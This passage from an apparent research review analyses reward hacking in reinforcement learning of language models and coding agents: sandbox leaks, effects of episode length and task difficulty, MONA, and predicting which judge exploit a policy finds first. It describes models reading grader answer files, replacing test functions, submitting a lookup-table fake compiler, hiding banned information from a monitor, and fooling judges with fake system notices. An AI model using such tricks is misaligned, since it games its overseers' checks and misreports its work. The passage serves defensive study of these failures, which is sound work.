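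| Flaw | Check before training | What the check can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Later versions in the project's history | List everything saved after the task's starting point | The same versions on the web |
| Stray copies of the solution | Search all files, including stored downloads and build folders, for distinctive lines of the official fix | Compressed or reworded copies |
| Access to the web | Try to reach the project's online pages from inside the sandbox | Permitted services that also carry the code |
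| Clues in the data attached to a prompt | See whether a simple keyword rule can guess the answer | Clues too subtle for the rule |
| Readable tests | Try to open the test files with the model's permissions | Whether a model will tailor its program to them |
| Editable tests | Change a test and see whether the score changes | Ways to alter the result without changing the file |
| Replaceable test function | Submit a wrong program that defines its own version | Other parts of the grader that a program can replace |

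A script can also confirm that a repair worked. *Agent Lightning v1.0* hides the project's history from the model and permits connections only to approved services. Both restrictions are easy to test from inside the sandbox. *Maco-RL* describes removing build folders and duplicate source code, then restoring the original test files before scoring. After the test files are restored, the check for editable tests should find that changing a test has no effect on reward.

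Scripts are weakest at catching leaks that the model has to infer. In one evaluation that Jain describes, a model was working on an old bug in jq, a data-processing program. It tried to reproduce the bug with the copy of jq installed on the machine, but the bug didn't appear because that copy already included the fix. The model concluded that someone had already solved the problem and went looking for the solution. A script that searches for lines of the official fix would not have flagged the installed copy of jq.

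A model may have memorized a task's answer, which no search of the sandbox can detect. When OpenAI reviewed SWE-bench Verified, every leading model it tested could reproduce the official fix or exact details of the task description for at least some tasks. A developer can check for memorization by giving the starting policy a task description without the project's files and asking for the fix. A close match to the official code would be a reason to leave the task out of training, though a short, obvious fix could match by chance.

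## Long episodes, large tasks and broad tool access

Rollouts on the DeepChem task were capped at 80 turns, but some newer tasks for coding agents take thousands. *SWE-Marathon* (Desai, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 20 projects that would take an expert 40 to 400 hours, such as building a C compiler or a copy of the workplace chat program Slack. The median attempt took 2,347 steps, compared with 187 on SWE-bench.

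Longer episodes and broader tool access could increase reward hacking. Each step gives the model another chance to come across a loophole, and each tool lets it reach more of the environment. Reward at the end of an episode also reinforces early steps that prepare for a hack, such as downloading a project's history on turn 3 to copy the fix from it on turn 60.

Long tasks and broad tool access also make an agent's work harder to check. In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) point out that a long task gives an agent time to tamper with the tools used to oversee it and to reach situations that people understand less well. *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (2026) argues that graders cover a shrinking share of what matters as designers add tools, because the number of tool combinations grows faster than the number of tools, while the work of building checks grows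 at most in proportion to the number of tools. Ten tools make 45 pairs, and twenty make 190. The argument applies less to a grader that tests only the finished program, because it doesn't need a separate check for each pair. But such a grader can miss side effects, like the duplicate payment request in AppWorld.

### How small chances add up

Suppose an agent has the same small chance, p, of meeting a loophole at every step. Over n steps, the chance adds up as it does for an attacker who submits several wrong patches:

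chance of meeting it at least once = 1 − (1 − p)^n

If p, the chance of meeting the loophole on any one turn, is 0.1%, the chance of meeting it at least once is 3.9% in 40 turns, 7.7% in 80 and 90% in 2,347. Training adds more opportunities by sampling several rollouts per prompt. In a GRPO group of ten rollouts, the chance that at least one meets the loophole is 33% with 40 turns each and 55% with 80. Deng and colleagues found that sampling more rollouts per prompt could make hacking start earlier, probably because a rare hack was more likely to appear and earn reward.

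The formula assumes that the steps are independent, so an agent's chance of hacking at one step doesn't depend on what it has already done or seen. Agents don't behave this way. In the ten-game Wordle runs of *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, the models that kept hacking had often played several games before their first hack, so their chance of hacking started low and ended close to 100%.

The chance of meeting a loophole also differs between environments. An average of 0.1% per step could mean that one environment in ten has a 1% chance per step and the others have none. The overall chance would then be 5.5% in 80 steps and could never exceed 10%, however long the episodes. A forecaster who applied the average to every environment would predict 90% for the longest tasks. The formula also gives only the chance of meeting a loophole. For a hack to succeed, the policy must also use the loophole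 and the grader must accept the result.

Hacking rates on long tasks vary widely. Desai and colleagues ran 13 combinations of model and agent software five times on each of a set of long programming projects. A language-model judge found attempted exploits in 13.8% of the 1,300 rollouts, counting early moves such as reading a solution file. MIRI reports that the evaluator METR found attempts in about 80% of Claude Opus 4.6's runs on an early version of MirrorCode, another set of long programming tasks. Desai and colleagues had used an adversarial agent to find and remove shortcuts beforehand, which may explain part of the difference. Neither figure comes with a rate for short versions of the same tasks, so these results don't show whether length made hacking more common.

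### Longer chains of tasks

*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) varies how many steps an agent must complete in a row. It covers four kinds of work: building a data pipeline, tracing a fault through log files, speeding up a program, and rebuilding a dataset from scattered pieces. Each has six steps. An agent can attempt a step alone or in a chain, where later steps depend on the files it produced earlier. The agent has a shell, a Python interpreter and file access, but no internet.

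Thaman left shortcuts in the tasks of the kinds that are common in public evaluations. In one log task, the honest method takes about eight tool calls. OpenAI's o3 listed the contents of the task folder, found a file of answers meant for the grader, and copied them in two calls. In a data task, DeepSeek-R1-Zero read the program that checked submissions, found that the program never loaded the trained model, and submitted invented scores with an empty model file.

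Across 13 finished models, exploit rates ranged from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 to 11.8% for o3 and 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. All the models had the same tools, so a forecaster who knows that an environment includes a shell can infer little about the risk without also knowing the model. DeepSeek-V3, which shares its architecture and initial training data with R1-Zero, had a rate of 0.6%. R1-Zero's later training relied on reinforcement learning, while V3's relied mainly on imitating examples. This suggests that reinforcement learning made hacking more common, but the two models' later training differed in other ways.

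Exploits were rare in chains of one or two tasks and became somewhat more common as chains grew to four. The average rate jumped to 8.1% at five tasks, then levelled off or fell slightly. If every task added the same independent chance of an exploit, the rate would have risen to about 11% at seven.

Thaman attributes the jump to how the tasks are checked. In the first four steps, an agent can check its own work, for example by counting records. The fifth step is the first one the grader checks against something the agent cannot see, such as hidden data. Longer chains therefore differ from shorter ones in both length and kind of checking. Moving the hidden check to the second step would show which matters more. The sample is also small, with five chains per model at each length, so 8.1% is about five chains out of 65.

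Thaman also wrote harder versions of the tasks, with more data and tighter limits on time and memory but the same shortcuts. The exploit rate rose for all 13 models, from 13.9% to 22.3% for R1-Zero and from 0% to 1.8% for Sonnet 4.5. The harder tasks were also longer, with a successful honest attempt taking a median of 23 tool calls instead of 12.

Changing the environment made a large difference:

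| Change to the environment | Average exploit rate |
|---|---|
| None | 6.5% |
| File names or codes that differ in every task | 5.2% |
| Checks on each step | 4.4% |
| Fewer files within reach | 4.1% |
| Stricter reading of answers, and protected grading files | 3.8% |
| All four | 0.8% |

Task success barely changed, from 83.2% to 82.8%. The models kept their shell and Python interpreter throughout, so developers may be able to reduce hacking by limiting what the tools can reach instead of removing them. Part of the fall in hacking was automatic, because a model can't read an answer file that has been removed.

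How often models hack also depends on how much effort the exploit takes. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* tested six ways of storing the Wordle solution, from a file whose location was given in the prompt to an encrypted file among decoys. Hacking became less common as the file became harder to reach. Two of the five models opened it every time when the prompt gave its location, and never otherwise. The number of steps in the shortest exploit may therefore predict hacking better than the number of tools.

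### Larger programs and thinner tests

Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026), in *SpecBench*, studied the size of the program an agent has to write. Their 30 tasks range from a parser for a simple data format, which took about 1,500 lines in the reference version, to an operating-system kernel of about 110,000 lines. The agent can run a set of visible tests that check features one at a time. Hidden tests then use the same features in combination. The measure of hacking is the difference between the two scores:

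gap = share of visible tests passed − share of hidden tests passed

The 90th-percentile gap, which only one run in ten exceeds, grew by about 28 percentage points for every tenfold increase in code size. This trend describes bad cases rather than typical ones. Going from the parser to the kernel, a 73-fold increase in code size, would add about 52 points (28 × log₁₀ 73). But code size leaves most of the variation unexplained (R² = 0.21).

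Larger programs also had fewer visible tests per line of code. Tasks under 10,000 lines averaged 53 visible tests for 5,100 lines, about ten per thousand. Tasks of 25,000 lines or more averaged 54 for 45,600 lines, just over one per thousand. The wider gap could therefore come from weaker testing rather than size. Zhao and colleagues added visible tests that combined features. The gap fell from 35 points to 9 on a database task, but it rose by 25 points on the C compiler and hardly changed on several other tasks. Missing tests seem to explain some of the gap, and some combinations of features may be hard to get right.

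Much of the gap also came from agents writing features that worked separately but failed together, which isn't hacking in the usual sense. Deliberate exploits were rare. One database passed every visible test but only 35% of the hidden ones because its parts did not share information about the tables.

The clearest exploit was a fake compiler that looked up stored results in a 2,900-line table. The agent had produced those results by running the visible test programs through a real compiler. The fake compiler passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. Earlier in the same run, the agent had written a genuine compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. The search program that managed the agent's attempts chose the fake one because it had the higher visible score. Reinforcement learning on the visible tests would also favour the fake compiler.

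More capable models had smaller gaps in Zhao and colleagues' experiments, though even the best had some. MIRI notes that more capable models mostly cheated more in *ImpossibleBench* and Cursor's evaluation. The results may differ because the studies measure different things. A weak model that tries to do the task as intended can still have a large gap in *SpecBench*, but it can't pass a test in *ImpossibleBench* that contradicts the task. A small gap is therefore not evidence that a strong model won't deliberately look for exploits.

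### Finer control and sudden changes

These results all come from finished models, but an earlier experiment varied the available actions during training. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, trained policies in four simulated environments with nine flawed rewards. In a traffic simulation, the policy controlled the acceleration of some cars. Pan and colleagues rounded its choices to coarser or finer steps while keeping the model's size fixed. Finer control lowered the true reward, which measured what the designers wanted, but left the flawed reward about the same, so monitoring only the training reward would not have revealed the harm.

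*The Effects of Reward Misspecification* tested nine rewards on models of different sizes. For four of the rewards, behaviour changed suddenly once the model passed a certain size. One reward was for high average speed, although the goal was to shorten journeys. Smaller models let cars merge onto a motorway. Larger models stopped a car on the slip road so that the many cars already on the motorway didn't have to slow down. This raised the average speed, but the stopped car never reached its destination. Extrapolating from smaller models would not have predicted this change.

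Later experiments with language models provide related evidence but do not repeat the test of finer control. The LeetCode model's hacking also increased abruptly, but during a single training run instead of at a particular model size. *OpenReward* (2025) describes training a model to judge long answers with the help of search tools. The training rewarded tool use only when the final judgment was correct. Without that condition, the model searched too much, and with a reward for the judgment alone, it searched too little. Changing the reward alone changed how the model used its tools, so the number of tools would not have predicted the excess searching.

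### Limiting how far back reward reaches

MONA, short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", tests one way in which length could matter. Ordinary reinforcement learning credits an action with all the reward that follows it. MONA credits it only with its immediate reward and an overseer's judgment of how useful it will be later:

ordinary credit = reward now + expected reward from all later steps

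MONA credit = reward now + overseer's approval now

In one experiment, Farquhar and colleagues had Gemini 1.5 Flash write tests for a programming problem and then a program to pass them. The grader rewarded tests for being valid and correct but not for covering the whole problem. With ordinary training, the model learned to write very simple tests that a poor program could easily pass. MONA used the same rewards but gave the tests no credit for the program's later success. The model trained this way earned less reward in training but did better on held-out, high-quality tests.

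In another experiment, the model summarized a loan application and then approved or rejected it from the summary alone. In this artificial dataset, nationality determined the right answer, but a monitor penalized any mention of it. With ordinary training, the model learned to hint at nationality by describing the same finances more or less favourably, but it did not do this with MONA.

A third experiment varied more gradually how far ahead training counted reward. On a small grid, a program is meant to push one box into a hole, and a camera ends the episode when it detects this. The program can block the camera and push in two boxes instead. Each box adds 1 to the reward, and each move subtracts 0.01. Suppose the exploit takes 20 extra moves. Over the whole episode, it gains 1 − 20 × 0.01 = 0.8. If training counts only the next five moves, starting the exploit loses 0.05 and gains nothing.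 Farquhar and colleagues found that hacking became more likely as training counted rewards further ahead. When the overseer's approval was less accurate, training had to count rewards further ahead for the program to learn the task at all.

The approval must not depend on what happens later. When Farquhar and colleagues based it on the decisions that a fixed copy of the model made from each summary in the loan task, the hidden hints returned. Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, replaced a perfect overseer with a trained one in the grid environment. The published results showed 91.5% hacking with ordinary training and none with MONA, which led to the intended behaviour 99.9% of the time. Heath's best trained overseer also produced no hacking, but the program behaved as intended only 11.9% of the time. Heath's pilot runs had at most 3,072 training steps, compared with about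 a million in the original, so the program may not have had time to learn.

MONA shows that rewarding an early step for later results can cause hacking when that step earns no reward by itself. It does not show that longer episodes cause hacking, because the tasks were the same length under both methods. MONA's method also can't prevent exploits that work in a single step. The LeetCode model replaced the test function in the same response as its solution, so there was no later reward to cut off. An inspector could still check whether an exploit needs a preparatory step that earns no reward by itself.

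### Separating length from difficulty and size

Longer tasks are usually harder and involve more code, so simply comparing long and short tasks would not separate the effects of length, difficulty and code size. Some evaluations partly separate them. In a smaller study appended to *SpecBench*, Zhao and colleagues gave agents up to 100 attempts to improve the same code for graphics processors. They counted a hack when the code ran faster in isolation but did not speed up the training of a full model. The gap between apparent and real success grew from 26.4 percentage points after ten attempts to 57.8 after 100. The tasks stayed the same, so neither difficulty nor program size can explain the increase. But the search kept versions with high scores, so more attempts also meant more selection for code that scored well without speeding up training.

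Harder tasks can also increase hacking without longer episodes. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* made Wordle both harder and shorter by cutting the number of guesses from six to two. Hacking generally rose with difficulty across the games tested. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026) reports a similar effect during training. A model trained on easier coding problems hacked less, even when those runs were doubled from 400 to 800 steps.

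None of these studies trains a language model on the same tasks with different episode lengths, and none varies program size in training while holding difficulty and test coverage fixed. A direct test of length would train identical policies on tasks like the DeepChem bug, with limits of 40 and 80 turns and no penalty for long attempts, and record when each exploit began. If any extra hacks under the 80-turn limit mostly began after turn 40, the longer limit probably gave the policy more chances to hack. If they began earlier, the longer limit may have made it worthwhile to start exploits that take many turns to finish. The longer limit would also let the policy finish more tasks honestly, so the comparison would be clearest on tasks where its honest success rate was the same under both limits.

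## Tasks that are too hard, too easy or impossible

Training reinforces an exploit more strongly when the policy rarely solves the task honestly. An exploit that the grader accepts gets a large advantage when the other rollouts in its group fail. When most of them pass, the exploit earns the same reward as the correct answers, so its advantage is small.

### The value of a rare reward

Suppose a group has eight rollouts, each with a reward of 1 or 0, and the grader accepts a share q of them. The mean reward is then q, so a rewarded rollout is 1 − q above the mean. The squared differences from the mean add up to 8q(1 − q). Lyu and colleagues use the version of the standard deviation that divides this sum by seven, one less than the group size:

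standard deviation = √(8q(1 − q) ÷ 7)

advantage of a rewarded rollout = (1 − q) ÷ standard deviation = √(7(1 − q) ÷ 8q)

With one success in eight, q is 0.125 and the advantage is about 2.5. With five successes, q is 0.625 and the advantage is about 0.7. (The DeepChem example divided by the full group size when computing the standard deviation, which would give 2.6 and 0.8.) An exploit that is the only success in its group therefore gets more than three times the advantage of an exploit that passes alongside four correct answers. Dr. GRPO, which skips the division by the standard deviation, narrows the gap, with advantages of 0.875 and 0.375.

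Hard problems also produce many groups in which every rollout fails, and these groups teach the model nothing. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, give the chance that all eight rollouts get the same reward when the policy succeeds with probability p:

chance of no signal = p⁸ + (1 − p)⁸

If a policy solves a problem 5% of the time, there is a 66% chance that all eight rollouts in a group will fail and give no training signal. Using recorded solve rates for 215,608 mathematics problems, Bay and Yearick calculated that 44% of groups of eight would give no signal. If the grader accepts an exploit in one rollout and the other seven fail, the update reinforces only the exploit.

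In an impossible task, every rollout that earns reward does so through an exploit. Such tasks are easy to create by accident, as Rajan's faulty repairs to coding tests showed. If a test rejects the correct solution but still passes an exploit, training can reinforce only the exploit.

### Coding problems with the loophole left open

The arithmetic suggests that hacking should start sooner when honest reward is scarce. *From Rebound to Remedy* (Wu and Tang, 2026) tested this on LeetCode problems with two small models, Phi-4-mini-instruct and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. As in the earlier LeetCode experiment, the models could replace the function that tested their programs, but the prompt never told them to.

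From the first step, many rollouts replaced the tests, but most gained nothing because the models wrote genuine checks that their own programs failed. From about step 10 to step 25, the models mostly tried to solve the problems, which were of medium and high difficulty, but seldom succeeded. Then they went back to replacing the tests, this time with print statements that could not fail. Both models followed this pattern with all five random seeds.

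Wu and Tang then switched to easy and medium problems. Phi-4-mini kept solving them honestly and never returned to hacking, but Llama, which solved fewer of them, did. Easy problems differ from hard ones in other ways, such as program length, so Wu and Tang also varied the supply of honest reward directly. They limited how many correct rollouts, out of 256, could contribute to each update. As they lowered the limit from 50 to 10, both models turned to successful hacking sooner. This is good evidence that scarce honest reward matters in itself, at least for small models that already attempt the exploit.

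*Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* similarly reports that hacking began about 70 steps later, on average, when the model trained on easier coding problems.

Models also hacked more on harder tasks when they were evaluated after training, in both *Hack-Verifiable Environments* and Thaman's benchmark. The advantage formula cannot explain this, because a model's parameters don't change during an evaluation. Thaman suggests that models take a shortcut when it is simpler than the honest solution. If so, harder tasks increase the risk during training in two ways, because the policy tries exploits more often and each successful exploit is reinforced more strongly.

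A model can take longer to learn a difficult exploit. *Is It Thinking or Cheating?* (2025) describes training Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on mathematics problems with hints it could exploit. The model took longer to earn high reward when the hints were more complex, but every run ended close to the maximum reward.

### A hidden reward for one word

Prime Intellect, a company that offers hosted reinforcement learning, varied the honest reward more systematically in *Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (2026). Each run trained Llama 3.2 1B Instruct, a model with about one billion parameters, for 100 steps with a batch size of 128. One run cost $0.64 and took about half an hour.

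In most of the experiments, the model had to write a short text that met a list of requirements. For a text on the benefits of exercise, these included using exactly five sentences, no commas, no capital letters and the word "energy" at least twice. A program checked them and calculated a visible reward. A second program gave a hidden reward if the text contained an arbitrary word such as "silver". The prompt never mentioned this word. Training used a weighted average of the two:

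total reward = (1 − w) × visible reward + w × hidden reward

Here w is the weight on the hidden word. The word is unrelated to the task, so nobody has to judge whether a response is a hack.

The company first removed the list of requirements and asked for a story about an ancient forest. It chose six words that the model used at very different rates and did one training run with each as the hidden word.

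| Hidden word | Stories containing it before training | Steps until half the stories contained it |
|---|---|---|
| Tuesday | 0.16% | More than 100 (47.7% at step 100) |
| Copper | 0.31% | 45 |
| Ocean | 0.47% | 44 |
| Midnight | 1.56% | 18 |
| Forgotten | 7.81% | 11 |
| Whisper | 83.59% | 0 |

More common words generally spread sooner, which is expected if a word must appear before training can reward it. The order of the three rarest words by frequency is uncertain, because their percentages match one, two and three appearances in 640 stories, and a single appearance is compatible with a true rate anywhere from almost zero to nearly 0.9%. "Tuesday" may also have spread slowly because it fits badly in a forest story. As it spread, other words in the stories changed too, and the share of stories that mentioned iron rose by 20 percentage points. "Copper" fitted easily, as in "copper key",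 and the other words changed very little as it spread.

Prime Intellect concludes that rarity only delays a hack and never prevents it. The experiment supports this for exploits that appear about once in 640 responses, or once every five steps at this batch size. It can't support the same conclusion for much rarer exploits, because one that appears once in a million responses would probably never appear among the 12,800 responses of a 100-step run. EleutherAI also had difficulty getting Qwen 3 models to hack even with many exploits available, which is another reason for caution.

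### Unreachable, saturated and improvable rewards

The company then used "silver" as the hidden word and changed how it calculated the visible reward, while keeping the prompts the same.

| Visible reward | Its value during training | Steps until half the responses contained the word |
|---|---|---|
| Pass every check | Stuck near 0 | 38 |
| Pass the easiest check only | 1 from the start | 47 |
| Pass any one check | 1 from the start | 51 |
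| Average of all checks | Rose from 0.67 to 0.95 | 58 |
| Average of seven checks | Rose from 0.72 to 0.90 | 77 |

The word spread fastest when the model could not earn the visible reward at all, and next fastest when it earned the full visible reward from the start. It spread more slowly when the model could still improve.

If every response in a group gets the same visible score, whether perfect or zero, their rewards differ only by the bonus for the hidden word. GRPO then turns even a small bonus into a large advantage, as in the goblin example.

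The word "silver" spreads less easily when the visible scores differ. Suppose the word counts for 10% of the total score and the visible score counts for 90%. Four of eight responses have a visible score of 0.6, and the other four have 0.9. If "silver" appears in one of the weaker responses, that response earns 0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 = 0.64. The group's mean is about 0.69, so the update makes the response less likely despite the bonus. The update favors the word only when it appears in a good response, and it then also reinforces whatever made the response good.

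A task the model can improve at protects it from reward hacking only while there is room to improve. As the visible scores approach the maximum, they vary less, so the hidden word accounts for more of the remaining difference in reward. This may be why the run that averaged all the checks, which reached 0.95, hacked sooner than the run that reached 0.90.

### Fixes that made hacking faster

The company tried to stop the model from writing "silver" by telling it not to use any word containing the letter "v" and adding this requirement to the visible checks, but hacking increased.

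According to the company, the rule made the visible reward harder to earn. Many ordinary words contain a "v", so the visible score leveled off at a lower value, and the hidden word became the main way to earn more. The penalty for breaking the rule may also have been too small. If the visible reward averages ten checks, including this one, and the hidden word again counts for 10% of the total, then writing "silver" loses at most 0.9 × 1/10 = 0.09 and gains 0.1. A response that contains "have" or "very" has already failed the check, so adding "silver" doesn't reduce its visible score any further.

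A check that set the total reward to zero whenever "silver" appeared would have removed the incentive. The size of the penalty therefore matters when a developer patches a known exploit, as does the patch's effect on honest work. The developer could score a sample of honest responses before and after adding the check to see whether it made the task much harder.

A warning in the prompt also backfired. When the company told the model not to write about metals or metallic colours, hacking took off at step 41 instead of step 64. With a prompt that allowed the model to optimize for any scoring pattern, it took off at step 51. In a model with three billion parameters, the warning again sped up hacking (step 53 instead of 66), while the permissive prompt kept it from taking off within 100 steps. The company suspects that mentioning metals made "silver" more likely. A developer could check this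 before training by counting how often "silver" appears in samples with and without the warning.

### A problem of dynamics or of specification?

The company argues that reward hacking is better understood as a problem of training dynamics than as a badly specified reward. Its experiments show that exploitation of the same flaw can spread at different speeds, which a forecaster who looked only at the reward function would miss. But the flaw was itself a specification error, which the designers introduced deliberately. If they had set the weight on "silver" to zero, using the word would not have raised the reward at any difficulty setting.

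In all five runs in the comparison, more than half the responses eventually contained the word. Difficulty changed the timing by a factor of two, from 38 steps to 77, but did not prevent the hack. Some of the smaller differences may be due to chance, and the gap between 47 and 51 steps probably is, because the company gives only one onset step for each setting and Deng and colleagues found that onset varies between repeated runs of the same recipe.

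The models are also far smaller than those developers train as agents. The company cites slower hacking in its three-billion-parameter model as support for its account, but without added instructions, hacking began to rise sharply at nearly the same point in the two models, at steps 66 and 64. A stronger model might also reason about what the grader rewards instead of finding a rewarded word by chance.

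The argument about dynamics is still useful to a developer who can't find every flaw. Wu and Tang's results suggest that choosing solvable problems can sometimes keep exploitation of a known loophole from becoming dominant, at least during a short training run, though this is a weaker defence than closing the loophole.

### Why very easy tasks are sometimes safe

Prime Intellect's model hacked quickly on tasks where it already had a perfect visible score. In Lyu and colleagues' experiments with language-model judges, policies exploited the judge only on hard problems. The two results are compatible because the exploits earned reward in different ways.

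The word "silver" added a bonus to whatever the response had already earned. Even a perfect response scored higher with the word than without it, so solving the task honestly did not remove the incentive to hack. By contrast, a judge that wrongly accepts an exploit gives it the same reward as a correct answer. On an easy problem, most responses in the group already earn that reward, so an exploit has no advantage over them.

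An exploit that the judge sometimes rejects does worse than that. If the judge accepts it with probability a, its average advantage is:

average advantage = (a − q) ÷ standard deviation

Training therefore favours the exploit only if the judge accepts it more often than the group's average response. If the judge accepts an exploit half the time, training makes it more common on hard problems where the judge accepts 20% of all responses, and rarer on easy problems where the judge accepts 65%. Lyu and colleagues' easy and hard problems also came from different sources, so difficulty may not explain the whole difference in results.

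A model that replaces a test function earns no more than one that solves the problem, so easy problems should offer some protection against this exploit. Other exploits can earn more than honest work. Under ChatGPT's Nerdy reward, for example, a model that already answered well could still gain by adding goblins. A penalty for long attempts can also make an exploit earn more than an honest solution, because copying a fix takes fewer turns than working it out. A forecaster should therefore check whether an exploit can earn more than the best honest work, because if it can, easy tasks may be as risky as impossible ones.

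### Measuring difficulty beforehand

The most direct measure of a task's difficulty is the starting policy's success rate. A developer can estimate it by sampling several attempts at each task and counting the legitimate successes, as Lyu and colleagues did with eight attempts per problem. The developer should count with a stricter grader than the one used in training, if one exists, because an exploit that passes the training grader makes a hard task look easy.

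Eight failed attempts don't show whether a task is hard or impossible. A policy that solves a task 10% of the time will fail all eight attempts 43% of the time. Running a known correct solution through the grader is a better check. If the grader rejects it, the task may be impossible for any policy, in which case more samples won't help.

Other measures are easier to obtain but less exact. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (2026), an evaluation of finished models, sorts 89 tasks by the average time models took to solve them honestly. Tasks solved within five minutes count as easy, and tasks that no model solved count as hard. The hard group could therefore include impossible tasks, which would carry a different risk in training.

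Difficulty labels based on human effort or on other models can also mislead, because difficulty depends on the policy. Wu and Tang gave Phi-4-mini and Llama the same easy and medium problems, and only Llama went back to hacking. No one could have predicted this difference from the problems and their labels alone, but sampling both models would have shown that Llama solved fewer of the problems.

Difficulty also changes during a run. A task that the policy solves half the time at the start may give no signal a hundred steps later because the policy always solves it, while a task that seemed impossible may become solvable. Task order also matters. Deng and colleagues found that starting with the easier problems led to earlier hacking than many other orders did, possibly because the hard problems were then grouped together late in training. The average success rate for the whole set doesn't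 reflect this order, so a forecaster needs the rate for each task and the point in the run at which the policy will meet it.

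## Predicting which loophole a model will find first

A language-model judge often has several flaws at once. When Lyu and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct as a judge of mathematics answers, it accepted an empty claim of proof on 90% of problems, a claim of authority on 61% and a fake system notice on 30%. A policy could earn reward with any of these. Its developers would want to know which one it will find first so they can fix it or watch for it.

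### Counting rewards per step

Multiplying an exploit's exposure by the number of rollouts in a training step gives the number of rewards to expect:

rewarded exploits per step = rollouts per step × propensity × false-positive rate

Suppose a step has 256 rollouts. An exploit that the policy tries 2% of the time and the judge accepts 60% of the time earns 256 × 0.02 × 0.60, or about 3.1 rewards per step. One that the policy tries 0.5% of the time and the judge accepts 90% of the time earns about 1.2. The first exploit earns rewards more than twice as fast, but a developer who had tested only the judge would worry more about the second.

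An exploit that the policy never tries has an exposure of zero, however lenient the judge is. In *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026) conclude more generally that selection by reward cannot make a trait more common if none of the model's outputs show it.

### Fourteen exploits and seven judges

Lyu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on mathematics problems with whole-number answers, using a judge's verdict as the only reward. They tracked 14 kinds of exploit, 13 of them taken from the probes Huang and colleagues used on mathematics judges. Each replaces the answer with something worthless, such as a lone "{", the word "True" or the words "Thought process:".

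The untrained policy almost never wrote any of these strings, so Lyu and colleagues fine-tuned it to write them more often. They collected 2,000 of the model's own correct answers, replaced some with exploit strings, and trained the model on the result. They made three versions of the policy and rotated the proportions among the strings, so that each string made up 0.3% of the examples for one version, 1.2% for another and 4.0% for the third. This separated how often a policy writes a string from how readily a judge accepts it, which might otherwise be correlated.

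To measure propensity, they sampled 4,000 responses from each version on each set of problems, about 5% as many as a training run generates. To measure the false-positive rate, they submitted each string to each judge as the answer to 471 problems. They multiplied propensity by the false-positive rate and recorded the resulting scores before training.

Lyu and colleagues did 36 main runs of 300 steps each. Twenty-four combined four judges with the three versions of the policy and two sets of problems, one hard and one easy. Nine tested three more judges on the hard problems. The last three were controls, in which the policy had the same fine-tuning but without any exploit strings. Every ten steps, the researchers tested the policy on separate problems and used a rule-based checker, hidden from the policy, to confirm that the accepted exploits were wrong.

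### Which exploit came first

The policy learned to exploit the judge in 12 runs, and in all of them the exploit with the highest exposure (propensity multiplied by false-positive rate) took hold first. The exploit with the highest false-positive rate came first in only six. In five runs, the exploit that took hold first had neither the highest propensity nor the highest false-positive rate.

Lyu and colleagues also used AUROC to measure how well each score separates exploits that took hold from those that didn't. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen exploit that took hold scores higher than a randomly chosen one that didn't. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The 24 runs with the original four judges provide 336 combinations of run and exploit, and the exploit took hold in nine of them.

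| Score | AUROC, 24 runs | First exploit correctly identified, 12 runs |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure | 0.974 | 12 |
| False-positive rate alone | 0.937 | 6 |
| Propensity alone | 0.847 | 2 |
| Judge's inaccuracy on ordinary answers | 0.379 | Cannot distinguish exploits |

The false-positive rate predicted well by itself, probably because most of the task is ruling exploits out. One of the four judges, xVerify-0.5B-I, accepted no string on more than 0.4% of problems, and no policy exploited it. Anyone with the judge's error rates could have predicted that. Propensity mattered most for choosing among exploits that a judge often accepted. Accuracy on ordinary answers did worse than guessing. Its score was below 0.5, which means that the policies tended to exploit the more accurate judges. This agrees with the puzzling result in Huang and colleagues' experiments, where a policy exploited a fine-tuned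 judge but not the less accurate original.

Exposure also partly predicted whether a run would end in exploitation at all. No exploit in the main runs took hold with an exposure below 1.92 rewards per step. Of the 21 runs that combined hard problems with a policy taught the exploits, 13 had at least one exploit above that level. Twelve of those 13 ended in exploitation, and none of the other eight did. Lyu and colleagues set the threshold using some of these same runs, so the nine runs with held-out judges are the fairer test. The threshold correctly predicted the outcome in eight of those nine.

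The threshold fails on easy problems. Exploits with exposures as high as 9.4 never spread there, although the judges were just as lenient, accepting 14.7% of the exploits they saw on both sets. An exploit gains little there because most honest answers also pass. Lyu and colleagues therefore calculated a second score, which multiplies an exploit's average advantage by its propensity:

expected advantage = propensity × (false-positive rate − q) ÷ √(q × (1 − q))

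Here q is the share of the starting policy's responses that the judge accepts. For the exploit that the policy tries 2% of the time and the judge accepts 60% of the time, the score is 0.02 × 0.4 ÷ 0.4 = 0.02 if q is 20%, as on hard problems. If q is 65%, as on easy ones, the score is slightly negative, so training should make the exploit rarer. This score had an AUROC of 0.993 and identified the same 12 winners. Testing the score was a secondary analysis, but it needs no extra fitting, and a developer whose tasks vary in difficulty would do better to use it than exposure alone.

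### Patching one loophole

Developers who discover a loophole usually close it. To simulate this, Lyu and colleagues repeated four runs with a rule that rejected one exploit, and recorded new predictions beforehand. They chose cases in which exposure and the false-positive rate predicted different exploits. Exposure predicted correctly in three of the four cases, and the false-positive rate in none.

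In two of these runs, they blocked the exploit with the highest false-positive rate. The policy wasn't using that exploit, and it exploited the same flaw as before. In the other two, they blocked the exploit that the policy had originally found first. The policy switched to a different one, and the patch delayed hacking by only 10 steps in one run and 20 in the other.

The failed prediction shows the weakness of exposure. The fake system notice ranked first by exposure, and the judge accepted it on 30% of problems. But the judge was already accepting 26% of the policy's responses, so the notice had almost no advantage over them and never spread. A claim of authority spread instead, although it ranked third by exposure.

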